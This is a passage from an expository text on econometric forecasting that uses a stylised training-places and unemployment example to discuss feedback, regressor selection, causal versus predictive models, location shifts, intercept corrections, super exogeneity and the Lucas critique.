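The extra 0.44 comes from the ratio in brackets in the formula above, which gives more weight to values of y1 that would have led officials to open 8 thousand extra places. In this example, the variance of the forecast errors is 1.25 with the simple calculation and 1.18 with the correct one. This modest improvement would be larger if officials reacted more strongly or had fewer other reasons to vary the number of places.

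If the minister had set the value of 8 by decree, without looking at unemployment, it would give no information about month T+1. The right forecast would then be 9, provided the equation still held under a decree.

Analysts can make the same mistake when they review past forecasts. They often rerun an old forecast with the actual values of the regressors to see how much of the error came from bad assumptions. In the example, rerunning it with 8 instead of 6 would explain 1.0 of the error in unemployment. On average, though, unemployment turns out 1.44 higher when places are 2 above expectations. The remaining 0.44 is an earlier surprise in unemployment, which the officials saw before the analyst did.

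### Two ways to handle feedback

The simplest solution is to skip the intermediate month and regress unemployment two months ahead directly on what is available today, here y(t) and x(t+1). In the example, the coefficients of this direct regression are both 0.4, so the forecast is 0.4 × 12 + 0.4 × 8 = 8, the correct value. The forecaster doesn't need an equation for places or a guess about their future.

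If places for month t+2 come out before unemployment for month t+1, the forecaster can simply add them to the regression, which then has coefficients of 0.18, 0.18 and 0.72. The 0.72 is larger than the 0.5 in the original equation because the latest number of places also provides information about the missing unemployment figure. With values of 12, 8 and 8, this regression gives the correct forecast of 9.44.

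Direct regression has some drawbacks. It requires a separate equation for each horizon. Successive forecast errors are correlated because a surprise in one month affects two forecasts in a row, so the usual standard errors are wrong. In the example with the two coefficients of 0.4, this correlation is 0.42. The coefficients also depend on the behaviour of both unemployment and the ministry. If officials stopped responding to unemployment, the correct coefficients would fall from 0.4 to 0.25, and the forecaster would have to wait for new data to estimate them.

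The alternative is to model unemployment and places together and work forward one month at a time. The places equation turns a forecast of 10 for unemployment into a forecast of 6 for places, the unemployment equation turns both into a forecast of 8 for unemployment the next month, and so on. A joint model can also use figures that arrive early, with the calculation that produced 9.44. If officials announce a new way of setting places, the forecaster can change that equation alone, as long as the new policy doesn't alter the other one. But a mistake in the places equation makes the unemployment forecast wrong too, and the error compounds over longer horizons.

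### When to drop a regressor

Even without feedback, a useful regressor can make a forecast worse if the forecaster has to guess its value. In the original training economy, this month's places help predict next month's unemployment, so a forecast two months ahead needs next month's places. The forecast error would have a variance of 3 if the forecaster knew next month's places, compared with 3.5 if the forecast left places out.

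Suppose the forecaster keeps places in the equation and assumes that next month's number will equal this month's. Econometricians call this a random walk forecast. Places in that economy are unrelated from month to month, each with a variance of 2, so the error in the guess has a variance of 4. The coefficient of 0.5 passes on a quarter of that:

3 + 0.5² × 4 = 4

This is worse than ignoring places. More generally, if the coefficient stays at its usual value, including a regressor improves the forecast only when the forecaster can predict that regressor more accurately than by assuming its average.

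A regressor also has a cost when its future value is known, because the forecaster must estimate its coefficient. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2021), in *Selecting a Model for Forecasting*, ask when that cost exceeds the benefit. Their 2018 conference slides give the calculation for two regressors with known future values. If σ² is the variance of the equation's error and T the number of periods, the average squared forecast error is

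with both regressors: σ²(1 + 3/T)

with the first only: σ²(1 + ψ²/T)(1 + 2/T)

The non-centrality ψ measures how clearly the second regressor's influence should show in the data, and is roughly the t-statistic the regressor would have without sampling error. Dropping the regressor leaves one fewer coefficient to estimate but moves its influence into the error. These two effects balance when ψ is close to 1.

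ψ is unobserved, but the squared t-statistic is on average about ψ² + 1, so the practical rule is to keep a regressor when its squared t-statistic exceeds 2. That corresponds to a significance level of 16 percent, much looser than the customary 5 percent. A forecaster who discards every regressor with a t-statistic below 2 will lose some that would have helped.

Castle and colleagues then let the average level of the second regressor jump by four of its standard deviations. The table gives the ratio of the squared forecast error without that regressor to the squared forecast error with it, for 50 periods of data. A ratio above 1 means that dropping the regressor increased the error.

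| Situation | Irrelevant (ψ = 0) | ψ = 2 | ψ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No jump, future value known | 0.98 | 1.06 | 1.30 |
| Jump next period, future value known | 0.71 | 1.93 | 5.58 |
| Jump next period, forecaster assumes the past average | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Jump in the latest period, forecaster assumes the latest value | 0.87 | 1.27 | 2.08 |

The third row is flat because a forecaster who assumes average values for all the regressors predicts the average outcome, whichever regressors are in the equation, so both forecasts miss the jump. In the other rows the threshold stays near ψ = 1, but jumps increase the loss from a wrong choice on either side of it. An irrelevant regressor will have a small estimated coefficient by chance, which does little harm until the regressor moves a long way. Castle and colleagues include this warning with their advice to select more loosely.

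In their simulations with 15 candidate regressors, forecast accuracy depended heavily on knowing the regressors' future values. In one set, eight regressors were relevant and their averages jumped in the forecast period. A forecaster who knew which regressors mattered and also had their future values got an average squared error of 1.55, compared with 17.56 when the same forecaster used the regressors' past averages instead. When the regressors had to be forecast, knowing which ones belonged in the equation gave the best results in only 4 of 14 cases. Averaging several forecasts did best overall, followed by a direct regression of the outcome on its own past.

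A real example weakly supports this. *Selecting a Model for Forecasting* compares forecasts of British inflation with and without unemployment as a regressor. The measure of forecast error was 0.530 without unemployment and 0.535 with its actual future value. It was 0.519 when the forecasters assumed average unemployment and 0.549 when they used a random walk forecast. The differences are tiny, and knowing future unemployment did not reduce the error.

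### Wrong assumptions in forecasts of German growth

Official forecasts usually depend on assumptions about the world economy, and forecasters of German growth publish some of these assumptions. Heinisch, Scaramella and Schult (2025), in *Assumption Errors and Forecast Accuracy*, used them to study how mistaken assumptions affect the forecasts. They collected 1,460 forecasts of annual GDP growth between 1992 and 2019, about half for the current year and half for the next. The 12 forecasters include German research institutes, the Bundesbank, the European Commission and the International Monetary Fund.

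Many of the forecasts included an assumed oil price (1,159), dollar-euro exchange rate (1,123) or growth rate of world trade (740). Fewer than 700 had all three. Heinisch and colleagues related the squared error in each GDP forecast to the squared errors in its assumptions, to test whether large errors occur together, regardless of their sign.

An ordinary regression may give the wrong answer. In the training example, regressing the error in the unemployment forecast on the error in assumed places would give 0.72, although an error in the assumption shifts the forecast by only 0.5 of its size. Similarly, an unexpected slump can lower both German growth and world trade. Heinisch and colleagues therefore instrumented each institution's squared assumption error with the average squared error of the other institutions for the same year and horizon. The same events tend to surprise the institutions,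 so the instrument is related to the institution's own error. The exchange rate had to be dropped because its instrument was too weak.

World trade mattered most. In the regressions that Heinisch and colleagues ran to check their instruments, its coefficient was mostly about 0.08 when they took the trade error as given and between 0.10 and 0.11 when they used an instrument for it. If an institution is wrong about trade growth by 3 percentage points, the squared error is 9, which adds 0.7 to the squared error in GDP growth with the first coefficient and about 0.9 with the second. An extra 0.9 would put an otherwise exact GDP forecast off by nearly one percentage point.

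They then applied double machine learning, which uses algorithms such as random forests to predict the variables from the controls and estimates the effect from the residuals. The controls were the institution, the year and the time remaining until the end of the target year. Ordinary instrumental variable regression failed with the full set of controls. The machine-learning estimates for trade remained positive and larger than those from ordinary regression, and nearly all were statistically significant.

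Heinisch and colleagues conclude that ordinary regression understates the causal effect of trade errors. The association is convincing, but the causal claim is less so. Using other institutions' errors as the instrument rules out one form of reverse causation, because one institution's mistake about GDP cannot cause them. But those errors can reflect a world slump that hits German growth directly, in which case the instrument has the same flaw as the variable it replaces. Squaring the errors also gives enormous weight to a few bad years, probably above all 2009, when world trade collapsed. Controlling for the year should remove much of this problem, and it lowered the ordinary estimate while raising the instrumental ones. Part of the gap between the methods may arise because some institutions publish annual averages and others year-end values, and such measurement noise tends to shrink an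 ordinary regression coefficient.

The evidence on oil is harder to interpret. Heinisch and colleagues describe the effect of oil price errors as small but consistent and significant when they discuss their estimates. In their conclusion, however, they call the evidence inconclusive and report that larger oil price errors were associated with smaller GDP errors in several specifications.

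## Why a relation that is not causal can forecast well, and when it stops

In the original training economy, the forecaster's coefficient of +0.5 has the wrong sign for the minister, yet no other coefficient on places forecasts unemployment as well. A coefficient that isn't causal can be the best one for forecasting because forecasting needs only a stable joint distribution. When that distribution changes, the forecasts can become less accurate, and a causal model may not forecast any better.

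### The most accurate coefficient

Suppose the forecaster predicts unemployment as b times the number of places and may choose any b. The mean squared error, which is the average of the squared forecast errors, is

var(y) − 2b · cov(x, y) + b² · var(x) = 3.5 − 2b + 2b² = 3 + 2(b − 0.5)²

The minimum is 3, at b = 0.5. Any other coefficient adds twice its squared distance from 0.5.

At that minimum, the forecast error must be uncorrelated with places. If the two were positively correlated, unemployment would tend to exceed the forecast in months with many places, and the forecaster could reduce the error by raising b, or by lowering b if the correlation were negative. The same reasoning applies to any two variables with finite variances, whatever connects them.

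| Information used to forecast unemployment | Coefficient on places | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Average unemployment only | none | 3.5 |
| Places, with the predictive coefficient | +0.5 | 3 |
| Places, with the structural coefficient | −0.5 | 5 |
| Places and weakness in demand | −0.5 | 1 |

A forecaster who used only the true effect of training would do worse than one who ignored training places. The first forecast subtracts the programme's effect but omits the slump that led officials to expand it, so its error is 2u + e, with variance 4 + 1 = 5.

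Once the forecaster can observe u, the only remaining error is e, which has a variance of 1, and the coefficient on places is causal as well as predictive.

Better forecasts do not always bring the coefficient that close to the causal one. Suppose a survey of employers measures u with an independent error that also has a variance of 1. The best coefficients are then 0.17 on places and 0.67 on the survey, and the mean squared error falls by more than a fifth, from 3 to 2.33. A minister who read the coefficient on places as an effect would still think that training raises unemployment.

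The forecaster does need the means, variances and covariances to be the same in the forecast period as in the data used for estimation. If they are, forecasts based on partial information are still right on average, as Hendry (2017) explains in *Imperfect Knowledge, Unpredictability and the Failures of Modern Macroeconomics*. Suppose the outcome depends on a full set of information plus an unpredictable shock, and the forecaster has only part of that information. The average outcome given that part is some function of it, and the errors around this function average zero, though they are larger than they would be with full information (3 compared with 1 in the table).

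### Ice cream, job searches and lost smell

Hyndman and Athanasopoulos give a simple example in the section *Correlation, causation and forecasting* of their forecasting textbook. Monthly ice-cream sales at a beach resort can predict the number of drownings reasonably well, because hot weather increases both ice-cream sales and swimming. They add that a model with temperature and visitor numbers would probably be better. Temperature doesn't directly cause drownings, but it is closer to the reason people swim. Such a model should also stay accurate for longer, since a rise in the price of ice cream would make the ice-cream model less accurate but wouldn't affect this one.

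The textbook also describes a company that faces a new competitor just as the economy begins to decline. The company cannot separate the two effects using its sales data. It can still forecast sales as long as the competitor's activity and the economy keep moving together as before, but it cannot reliably predict sales if the economy recovers and the competitor stays.

Internet searches can predict unemployment without causing it. *Forecasting unemployment using Internet search data via PRISM* (2020) uses searches such as "unemployment office" and "file unemployment" to forecast weekly unemployment claims in the United States. Its 25 search terms are those most closely correlated with the term "unemployment".

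It is less clear how much such searches improve forecasts. D'Amuri and Marcucci (2017), in *The predictive power of Google searches in forecasting US unemployment*, found that models with an index of Google job searches predicted the monthly unemployment rate outside the estimation sample better than most models based on new benefit claims, surveys or measures of policy uncertainty. The search models did relatively better at longer horizons. Tuhkuri (2015), in *Google Searches Predict Unemployment*, used a similar design but found modest, intermittent gains in accuracy that were limited to short-term forecasts. The review *Computational Socioeconomics* (2019) reports a model with search data that was 38.4 percent more accurate out of sample than an autoregression, which predicts a series from its own past. The modest estimate seems safer for planning, because search habits can change for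 reasons unrelated to the labour market. If states started paying benefits automatically, for example, searches for how to file a claim would fall even if unemployment did not.

*Can Auxiliary Indicators Improve COVID-19 Forecasting and Hotspot Prediction?* (McDonald, Bien and colleagues, 2021) measured the gains from adding other indicators to an autoregression for case rates in 306 American hospital regions. The autoregression predicted rates 7 to 21 days ahead from the current rate and the rates one and two weeks earlier. The study added the same three readings of one other indicator at a time and compared the forecasts from June to December 2020. Three of the five indicators came from insurance claims for doctor visits, one from a survey asking whether people knew anyone ill nearby, and one from Google searches about loss of smell or taste. These searches do not infect anyone, but an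 infected person may lose the sense of smell and look it up before appearing in the official count of positive tests.

All five indicators improved the forecasts overall, though one of those based on insurance claims helped very little. The best models beat a forecast of no change by about 20 percent at short horizons and 10 percent at the longest, on a score that penalizes both wide and inaccurate forecast ranges. But the autoregression alone also beat that forecast, and McDonald and colleagues call the further gain from the indicators modest. To check that this gain came from the indicators, they replaced each one with random draws from its own history, and the gain almost disappeared.

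McDonald and colleagues used only the figures available on each forecast date. When they repeated the exercise with figures that included later revisions, accuracy appeared up to 10 percent better than a forecaster could have achieved at the time. The indicators helped most when cases were flat or falling. When cases were rising, which is when hospitals most need a forecast, only the Google searches improved on the autoregression on average.

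### Whether causal models forecast best

Many economists have assumed that a model with the right causes must forecast better than one without them. In *Reformulating Empirical Macro-econometric Modelling*, Hendry and Mizon accept this for a stationary world, where means and variances never change. In that world, a model that uses all the available information and explains past data at least as well as its rivals will also forecast best on average at every horizon. Adding causal variables improves its forecasts. Other variables help only if they stand in for causes the model omits, as places do for weak demand.

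The result applies to a complete model. In the training economy, the equation with both places and demand gave the best forecasts, while the structural coefficient on its own gave the worst. Knowing one effect correctly therefore does not guarantee a good forecast, even when nothing changes.

When the data-generating process changes over time, the result holds only if the model matches it in every respect, including its future changes. The most damaging change is a location shift, a sudden change in the average level around which a series moves. Suppose a large employer in the training economy closes, and normal unemployment rises permanently by 3 thousand. Training still has the same effect, and places and demand vary as before. The forecaster doesn't know about the closure and keeps using the old equations. The table gives the mean squared errors for three ways of forecasting one month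 ahead.

| Forecast | Before the shift | Month of the shift | Later months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places and demand, with their causal coefficients | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Places only, with the predictive coefficient | 3 | 12 | 12 |
| Same as last month's unemployment | 7 | 16 | 7 |

The first two forecasts are now too low by 3 on average, which adds 9 to their mean squared errors every month. Repeating last month's figure is a poor method in normal times because it treats every temporary movement as permanent. It also misses the shift when it happens. But a month later, the latest figure includes the shift, and the method's error returns to its usual 7. It then beats a model with the right causes and the right coefficients, without using any information about causes.

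The better the causal model, the larger the shift must be for this to happen. Here the last-value forecast is more accurate if the shift exceeds the square root of 6, or about 2.4 thousand. In the simplest case, which Hendry and Mizon work through, a series varies around a constant mean with variance σ², and the mean jumps by s. Forecasting the old mean gives a mean squared error of σ² + s², and forecasting the latest value gives 2σ², so the latest value is the better forecast when the jump exceeds one standard deviation.

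In *On winning forecasting competitions in economics*, Clements and Hendry (1999) use this reasoning to explain which methods tend to win. They consider an economy with occasional breaks, in which every forecaster's model is wrong to some degree. They find that non-causal models do better at short horizons if the test period includes some time after a break, and illustrate this with a small monetary model of the United Kingdom.

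British money demand also shows how a sensible causal theory can produce years of bad forecasts. Economists had explained people's holdings of narrow money, roughly cash and current accounts, by the interest they gave up. Current accounts paid no interest, so the models measured this cost by the interest rate available elsewhere. The Banking Act of 1984 then allowed banks to pay interest on current accounts. In about six quarters the rate on these accounts rose from zero to near the competitive rate of about 12 percent, and people moved large sums into them. According to Hendry and Mizon, the old models forecast badly for many years afterwards. Models that measured the cost by the difference between the two interest rates continued to forecast well once the change was visible, with the same estimated parameters as before. Simple methods that adjusted quickly to the new level, like the last-value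 forecast, also did well.

Leaving out causes does not by itself prevent forecast failure. Hendry compares COMPASS, the Bank of England's theory-based model, with a plain autoregression for American output over the recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Economists ran COMPASS later, on data from before and during the recession. Both models predicted growth while output was falling sharply. An autoregression contains no theory, but its forecasts usually move back towards an average estimated from past data, just as a theory-based model's forecasts move back towards an equilibrium. If that average has moved, both models keep making errors in the same direction. The last-value forecast recovers because it does not return to any fixed level.

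### Accuracy does not test a causal claim

A model can forecast well or badly whether or not its causes are right. The models of British money demand with the corrected interest rate had a sound causal basis and forecast well. The older ones had much the same basis but failed because they measured one cause in a way that was no longer valid. The simple extrapolations included no causes and succeeded. A model with the wrong causes forecasts badly when an irrelevant regressor jumps to a new level and shifts the forecast, while the outcome stays where it was.

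A forecasting record therefore cannot show whether a model has the right causes. Hendry and Mizon conclude that relative forecasting success or failure is not a reliable basis for choosing between models, unless the only purpose is to forecast. In the training economy, a ministry that tried different coefficients on places and kept the one that forecast best would choose +0.5 over −0.5 and get the sign of the effect wrong.

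British data for 1962 to 1992 seem to support a theory in which changes in consumer spending are unpredictable, since past income adds nothing significant to an equation for consumption. Economists have sometimes read too much into this result. The relation between income and consumption shifted in the mid-1980s, when financial deregulation made it much easier to borrow. A well-known 1978 model that linked the two began to forecast badly after 1984, while a simple equation that predicted changes in the growth of consumption from their own past had smaller errors than usual. Hendry and Mizon argue that the lags of consumption stood in for the shift in credit, which made income look irrelevant.

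A causal model can still have advantages over the simple equation. One that included the change in credit markets could in principle have forecast better and would certainly have been more useful for policy. Some of the information was already available in 1985, when data from building societies (British mortgage lenders) suggested that mortgages had become much easier to get. Understanding the causes of one shift can also help forecasters with the next. The 1978 model included an adjustment for changes in purchase tax, which corrected its forecasts at the time. The same adjustment predicted the effects of introducing value-added tax and of doubling it in 1979.

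Stable forecasts are not good evidence of stable relations. A change in a slope may leave the average forecast error at zero and only make individual errors larger. If the equation has a coefficient of β on a regressor with mean zero and variance σx², and the true coefficient moves to β*, the variance of the error rises by (β* − β)²σx², which can be hard to notice against ordinary noise. Hendry and Mizon simulated two variables that each depended on the previous values of both. Halfway through 120 periods, three of the four coefficients changed sign, while both means stayed at zero. Even when given the date of the change, standard tests at the 5 percent level detected it in fewer than a quarter of 1,000 samples. Estimates from the full sample mixed the old and new relations and were misleading about how one variable responds to the other.

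### When the regressor is known and the forecast still fails

*An Open-model Forecast-error Taxonomy* (Hendry and Mizon, 2011) shows that a conditional forecast can fail badly even when the forecaster knows the regressor's future values and has the right coefficient on it, and the outcome never affects the regressor.

One of their simulations contains an equation of this form:

y(t) = 0.5 y(t−1) + z(t) + ε(t)

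Here z averages 5 and ε has a variance of 1. For example, y could be the number of people out of work and z the number of redundancies, which firms have to announce in advance, both in thousands. Half of those out of work in one month are still out of work in the next, and about 5 thousand newly redundant workers join them. Unemployment therefore averages 10 thousand, made up of about 5 thousand people who were already out of work the month before and 5 thousand who are newly redundant.

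Now suppose that people start taking longer to find jobs and the 0.5 rises to 0.75. Redundancies stay the same, and the forecaster knows next month's number exactly. The forecast is still 0.5 y(T) + z(T+1), so its error is

0.25 y(T) + ε(T+1)

y has averaged 2 × 5 = 10, so the error averages 0.25 × 10 = 2.5. This is 2.5 standard deviations of the monthly shock, enough to put a typical outcome outside a 95 percent forecast range.

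The failure comes from a location shift caused by a change in a slope, which is surprising because the equation has no intercept that could shift. Moving z(t) to the left-hand side leaves only a multiple of y(t−1) and a shock with mean zero on the right. But y(t−1) has a nonzero average, which comes from z, so when the slope of 0.5 changes, the long-run average of unemployment moves from 10 to 20.

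If z averaged zero, as a growth rate might, y would average zero too. The term 0.25 y(T) would then be positive about as often as negative, and the bias would vanish. In the simulation, Hendry and Mizon estimated the equation on 100 periods and made five forecasts after the change. The outcomes stayed within the forecast ranges when z averaged zero, but the forecasts clearly failed when z averaged 5. They also failed when z averaged zero but the equation had an intercept of 5.

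Measuring everything as a deviation from its normal level does not solve this, because the normal level itself has changed. The forecasts would have stayed right on average only if something else had offset the steeper slope. For instance, if the rise from 0.5 to 0.75 had come with 2.5 thousand more people leaving unemployment each month, unemployment would still have averaged 10.

Leaving redundancies out of the equation would have made the forecasts less precise, but the average error would still have been 2.5. Knowing z removes a bias only if the average of z shifts. If redundancies jumped from 5 to 8 a month and nothing else changed, a forecaster who knew this and had the right equation would make no systematic error. A forecaster who left redundancies out would be 3 too low in the first month. If the forecaster had to predict redundancies too, including them would reduce the bias only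 if the prediction missed the new average of 8 by less than 3.

Strong exogeneity allows the forecaster to take the path of redundancies as given, but it does not prevent the failure, because the rest of the equation can still change. Hendry and Mizon find that, with weak exogeneity alone, accurate forecasts of z also do not reduce the bias when the average of z is unchanged.

### Correcting a forecast after a shift

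Nobody can correct for an unexpected shift before it happens. Afterwards, a forecaster who keeps the old equation will go on making errors, even if each new forecast starts from the latest outcome. In the redundancies example, the errors grow because the old equation underestimates how much unemployment persists while unemployment keeps rising.

One remedy is differencing, which means forecasting changes instead of levels. The simplest version, the last-value forecast, predicts no change. Another remedy is an intercept correction, which keeps the equation but adds its latest error to the next forecast. The table gives the average errors in the redundancy example, where period 1 is the first period in which the coefficient is 0.75.

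| Period | Old equation | Last value | Old equation with intercept correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 3.13 | 1.88 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 3.59 | 1.41 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 3.95 | 1.05 | 0.35 |

The errors of the old equation approach 5, while those of the other two methods shrink by a quarter each period from period 2 onwards. The intercept correction does best here because it keeps the parts of the equation that are still correct, including the known number of redundancies. It also helps in the training economy after the employer closes. After the first month, it lowers the mean squared error from 10 to 2 for the complete causal model and from 12 to 6 for the forecaster's line, so both beat the last-value forecast, which has a mean squared error of 7. The causal model is again the most accurate, but only with a correction that has no causal content.

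An intercept correction also adds noise to the forecast. Without a shift, last month's error is pure chance, and adding it to the forecast doubles the variance of the forecast error. The mean squared error rises from 1 to 2 for the causal model and from 3 to 6 for the forecaster's line. The correction therefore lowers the mean squared error only when the shift is larger than the standard deviation of the equation's usual error. Forecasters can rarely be sure of that after one bad month, and even a moderate change in trend growth may take quite a few periods to detect. The correction can also respond to a mistake in the data. If the statistical office has overstated last month's unemployment by 2 thousand, the correction adds the full 2 thousand to the next forecast.

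Averaging several recent errors makes the correction less noisy but slower. With the average of the last four errors, the causal model's mean squared error in quiet months is 1.25 instead of 2. But one month after the shift of 3, it is still 6.3, and the correction is not complete for another three months.

Re-estimating the equation as new data arrive is still slower if the forecaster keeps all the old data. After ten years of monthly data and one year at the new level, the new months make up only 9 percent of the sample, so the estimated average has moved by about 0.3 of the required 3. Using only the latest 24 months would correct half the shift by then. But an equation with a constant and one regressor has an expected squared error about 8 percent above its minimum when estimated on 24 months, compared with less than 2 percent on 120. The shorter sample is therefore reasonable if shifts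 are frequent, but otherwise it discards useful data.

These remedies can make a forecast accurate again without improving the advice based on it. After an intercept correction, the forecaster's line adds 500 to predicted unemployment for every thousand training places, as it did before the employer closed. The last-value forecast does not use training places, so the minister gets no advice from it.

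## What a regression must satisfy before it can guide policy

An equation can guide the minister only if it includes training places and still holds after the ministry changes how it sets them. Engle and colleagues call a regressor that meets this requirement super exogenous. Such a regressor is weakly exogenous for the parameters of interest, and the conditional model stays the same when the process that produces the regressor changes, a property econometricians call invariance.

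No relation holds under every change, so Hendry and Santos (2010), in *An Automatic Test of Super Exogeneity*, define invariance for a particular class of interventions. An equation for unemployment might still hold if the training budget doubled, but not if a law made training compulsory.

### Why weak exogeneity does not settle it

Weak exogeneity requires the parameters of the conditional and marginal models to be free of each other within a single regime, meaning a period in which the ministry keeps to one way of setting places. It does not imply that the slope would stay the same if the ministry changed how it sets them.

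In the original training economy, the slope would change. As long as officials respond one for one to weak demand, the forecaster's line has

slope = −0.5 + 2/var(x)

error variance = 5 − 4/var(x)

The forecaster doesn't know the −0.5 or the 2, and so can't infer the slope from the variance of places within one regime. But when that variance changes, the slope changes too.

An equation can continue to hold when another part of the system changes, even if its regressor is not weakly exogenous. In the cobweb market, quantity is not weakly exogenous for an analyst who is sure that prices are stable. If growers became more cautious and their response to last season's price fell from 0.8 to 0.5, the price equation would still hold because buyers would have no reason to change their behaviour.

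### A change in the ministry's habits

Suppose the ministry lets local offices open and close courses for their own reasons, and the variance of v rises from 1 to 3. Officials still respond to weak demand, but it now accounts for a quarter of the variation in places instead of half:

var(x) = 1 + 3 = 4

cov(x, y) = −0.5 × 4 + 2 × 1 = 0

The predictive coefficient falls from 0.5 to 0, while the structural coefficient stays at −0.5. A thousand extra places are now a weaker sign of a slump, and the unemployment they prevent exactly offsets the unemployment they signal. The table gives the mean squared errors before and after the change.

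| Forecast of next month's unemployment | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Old line, with 0.5 on places | 3 | 5 |
| Best line using places alone | 3 | 4 |
| Places and demand, with their causal coefficients | 1 | 1 |

A forecaster who keeps using the old regression line would now do better to ignore places. The change does not affect the equation with both places and demand, so in that equation places are super exogenous for the coefficient of −0.5, at least for changes of this kind.

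The old line's errors still average zero, so the forecaster may take a while to notice the problem. It would be more obvious if the average number of places changed. If the minister permanently added a thousand places a month, unemployment would fall by 500 on average, but the line would predict a rise of 500, so its forecasts would be 1,000 too high on average. Castle, Hendry and Martinez (2016), in *Policy Analysis, Forediction, and Forecast Failure*, warn central banks that if a bank's model is misspecified, a change in the interest rate can make its inflation forecasts fail even when nothing else in the economy has shifted.

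### The Lucas critique

A complete equation may not be enough when people adapt to the policy. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), made this argument against the large econometric models of the time, which governments used to judge such questions as whether higher inflation would permanently lower unemployment. Lucas wrote these models as

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t))

where y is the state of the economy, x includes the policy variables, ε is a shock and θ is a set of fixed parameters. Economists estimated θ from past data and simulated the economy under different paths for x. The comparison makes sense only if F and θ are the same whichever path the government chooses.

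Lucas thought economic theory gave every reason to doubt that θ stays fixed when policy changes. F and θ summarize the decisions of households and firms, which depend on what they expect to happen. Their expectations depend on the policy rule, the way the government sets x in response to conditions, so a new rule will tend to change θ.

Consumption was the example Lucas thought easiest to discuss with confidence. Suppose households spend in proportion to their long-run income, which they have to estimate because some changes in income last and others are temporary. The economist John Muth had shown that the best estimate is a weighted average of past incomes, in which the latest has a weight of 1 − λ and

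(1 − λ)²/λ = variance of lasting changes / variance of temporary changes

If the ratio on the right is 0.5, then λ is 0.5, and an extra pound of income today raises the estimate of long-run income by 50 pence (ignoring a small adjustment for discounting). If the government then starts granting and withdrawing one-off tax rebates, raising the temporary variance tenfold, the ratio falls to 0.05 and λ rises to 0.8. An extra pound now raises the estimate by only 20 pence. An economist who simulated the rebates with the old coefficient would overstate their effect on spending by a factor of two and a half.

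In the consumption example, the slope changes because the response itself changes, whereas in the training example the forecaster's slope changes only because demand is missing from the equation. The case of employers who plan around the number of places they expect next month is like the consumption example. The slope there was 0.8δ, so if the ministry made places less persistent and the 0.8 fell to 0.4, the slope would halve without any confounder.

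Lucas accepted that the models forecast well in the short run. Forecasters often refitted their equations and used intercept corrections, which improved the forecasts but suggested that the parameters were drifting. He pointed out that if parameters follow a random walk, a model can have small forecast errors next quarter and still leave unlimited uncertainty about a policy's long-run results. The models' short-run accuracy was therefore no evidence that their simulations of policy were right.

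### Testing for invariance

If the process that produces the regressor has changed in the past, the analyst can check whether the conditional model changed at the same time. Hendry and Santos show what to look for when the variables are normal. Let μ(t) be the expected value of the regressor, β the coefficient of interest and γ the slope of the conditional model. Apart from a constant and any lags,

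expected y given x = γ·x + (β − γ)·μ(t)

If β equals γ, the second term vanishes, and the regressor's average can change without changing the equation. Otherwise the intercept changes too. In the training economy, β − γ is −0.5 − 0.5 = −1, so a permanent increase of a thousand places lowers the line's intercept by 1,000, which is the forecast error calculated above. The formula also covers Lucas's argument, because people may respond to the expected value of x with a coefficient of β while the econometrician uses the actual value.

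The first stage of the test checks the marginal model for breaks, without assuming when they happened. The analyst creates an indicator for every period, a variable that equals 1 in that period and 0 in all others. Since a regression cannot estimate as many coefficients as there are observations, in a simple version the analyst tries half the indicators, records the significant ones, and does the same with the other half. The analyst then tests the recorded indicators together and keeps those that are still significant. With 100 periods and a 1 percent significance level, about one indicator will be kept by chance. In the second stage, the analyst adds the kept indicators to the conditional model and tests whether they are jointly significant. If they are, the regressor is not super exogenous.

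In simulations with at least 100 periods, Hendry and Santos found that when super exogeneity held, the test rejected it about as often as it should, even after large changes in the regressor's mean or variance. The test was less reliable at detecting failures. Castle and colleagues later replaced the indicators with steps, which equal 1 up to some date and 0 afterwards. The table compares the two versions in nearly identical experiments, with 100 periods of data and a jump in the regressor's mean for the last 20. The slope of the conditional model is 2, and the coefficient of interest is either 0.75 (a large gap) or 1.75 (a small one). Entries are the percentage of samples in which the test detected the failure.

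| Jump, in standard deviations | Single periods, large gap | Steps, large gap | Single periods, small gap | Steps, small gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 92 | 2 | 13 |
| 2 | 11 | 100 | 3 | 60 |
| 3 | 76 | 100 | 11 | 82 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 42 | 91 |

The step version does much better, even at a stricter significance level (1 percent instead of 2.5). One step can represent a lasting shift that would otherwise take 20 separate indicators. Neither version is reliable when the gap is small and the regressor has not moved far, so a null result may reflect low power.

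### British money demand

Hendry and Santos applied the original version of the test to the demand for narrow money in the United Kingdom, using quarterly data from 1964 to 1989. Their conditional model explains real money holdings by total spending, inflation and the interest people give up by holding money. The marginal models for these three regressors had many breaks, as expected in a period that included two oil crises and the introduction of value-added tax.

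At the 1 percent level, ten indicators were significant in the first stage, but they were not jointly significant in the money equation (F = 1.28). At the 2.5 percent level, 37 were significant, and the second stage just rejected super exogeneity at the 5 percent level (F = 1.67). Hendry and Santos suspect this was partly because so many indicators left few observations to estimate the rest. At either level, only one indicator, for the second quarter of 1973, was also among those they had selected for the money equation. They conclude there is minimal evidence against super exogeneity.

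That seems a fair reading of the numbers, but the test may have missed the most interesting break, the steep fall in the cost of holding money after the Banking Act of 1984. None of the four indicators that the test found for the interest rate at the 1 percent level dates from those years. The fall was spread over about six quarters, so probably no single quarter stood out enough.

If the result is right, people kept to the same rule for deciding how much money to hold even though the behaviour of spending, inflation and interest rates changed. Hendry and Santos infer that people were not basing their expectations on models of these variables. People may instead have expected next quarter's values to equal this quarter's.

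Hendry (2000), in *Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique*, offers a general reply to Lucas. In an economy with sudden shifts, a sensible person may well prefer a simple forecasting rule that recovers quickly from a shift. The rule usually stays the same when policy changes, even though its forecasts change. The coefficients of the conditional model would then stay the same too. Hendry adds that econometric models usually break down because of a location shift, not a change in how people respond, so a forecasting failure is poor evidence for the Lucas critique.

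### What the tests miss

Hendry acknowledges a difficulty with his reply. When people change how they respond, slopes change, and such changes were hard to detect in Hendry and Mizon's simulation. Economists who find few of the effects Lucas described may therefore be using tests that would miss them.

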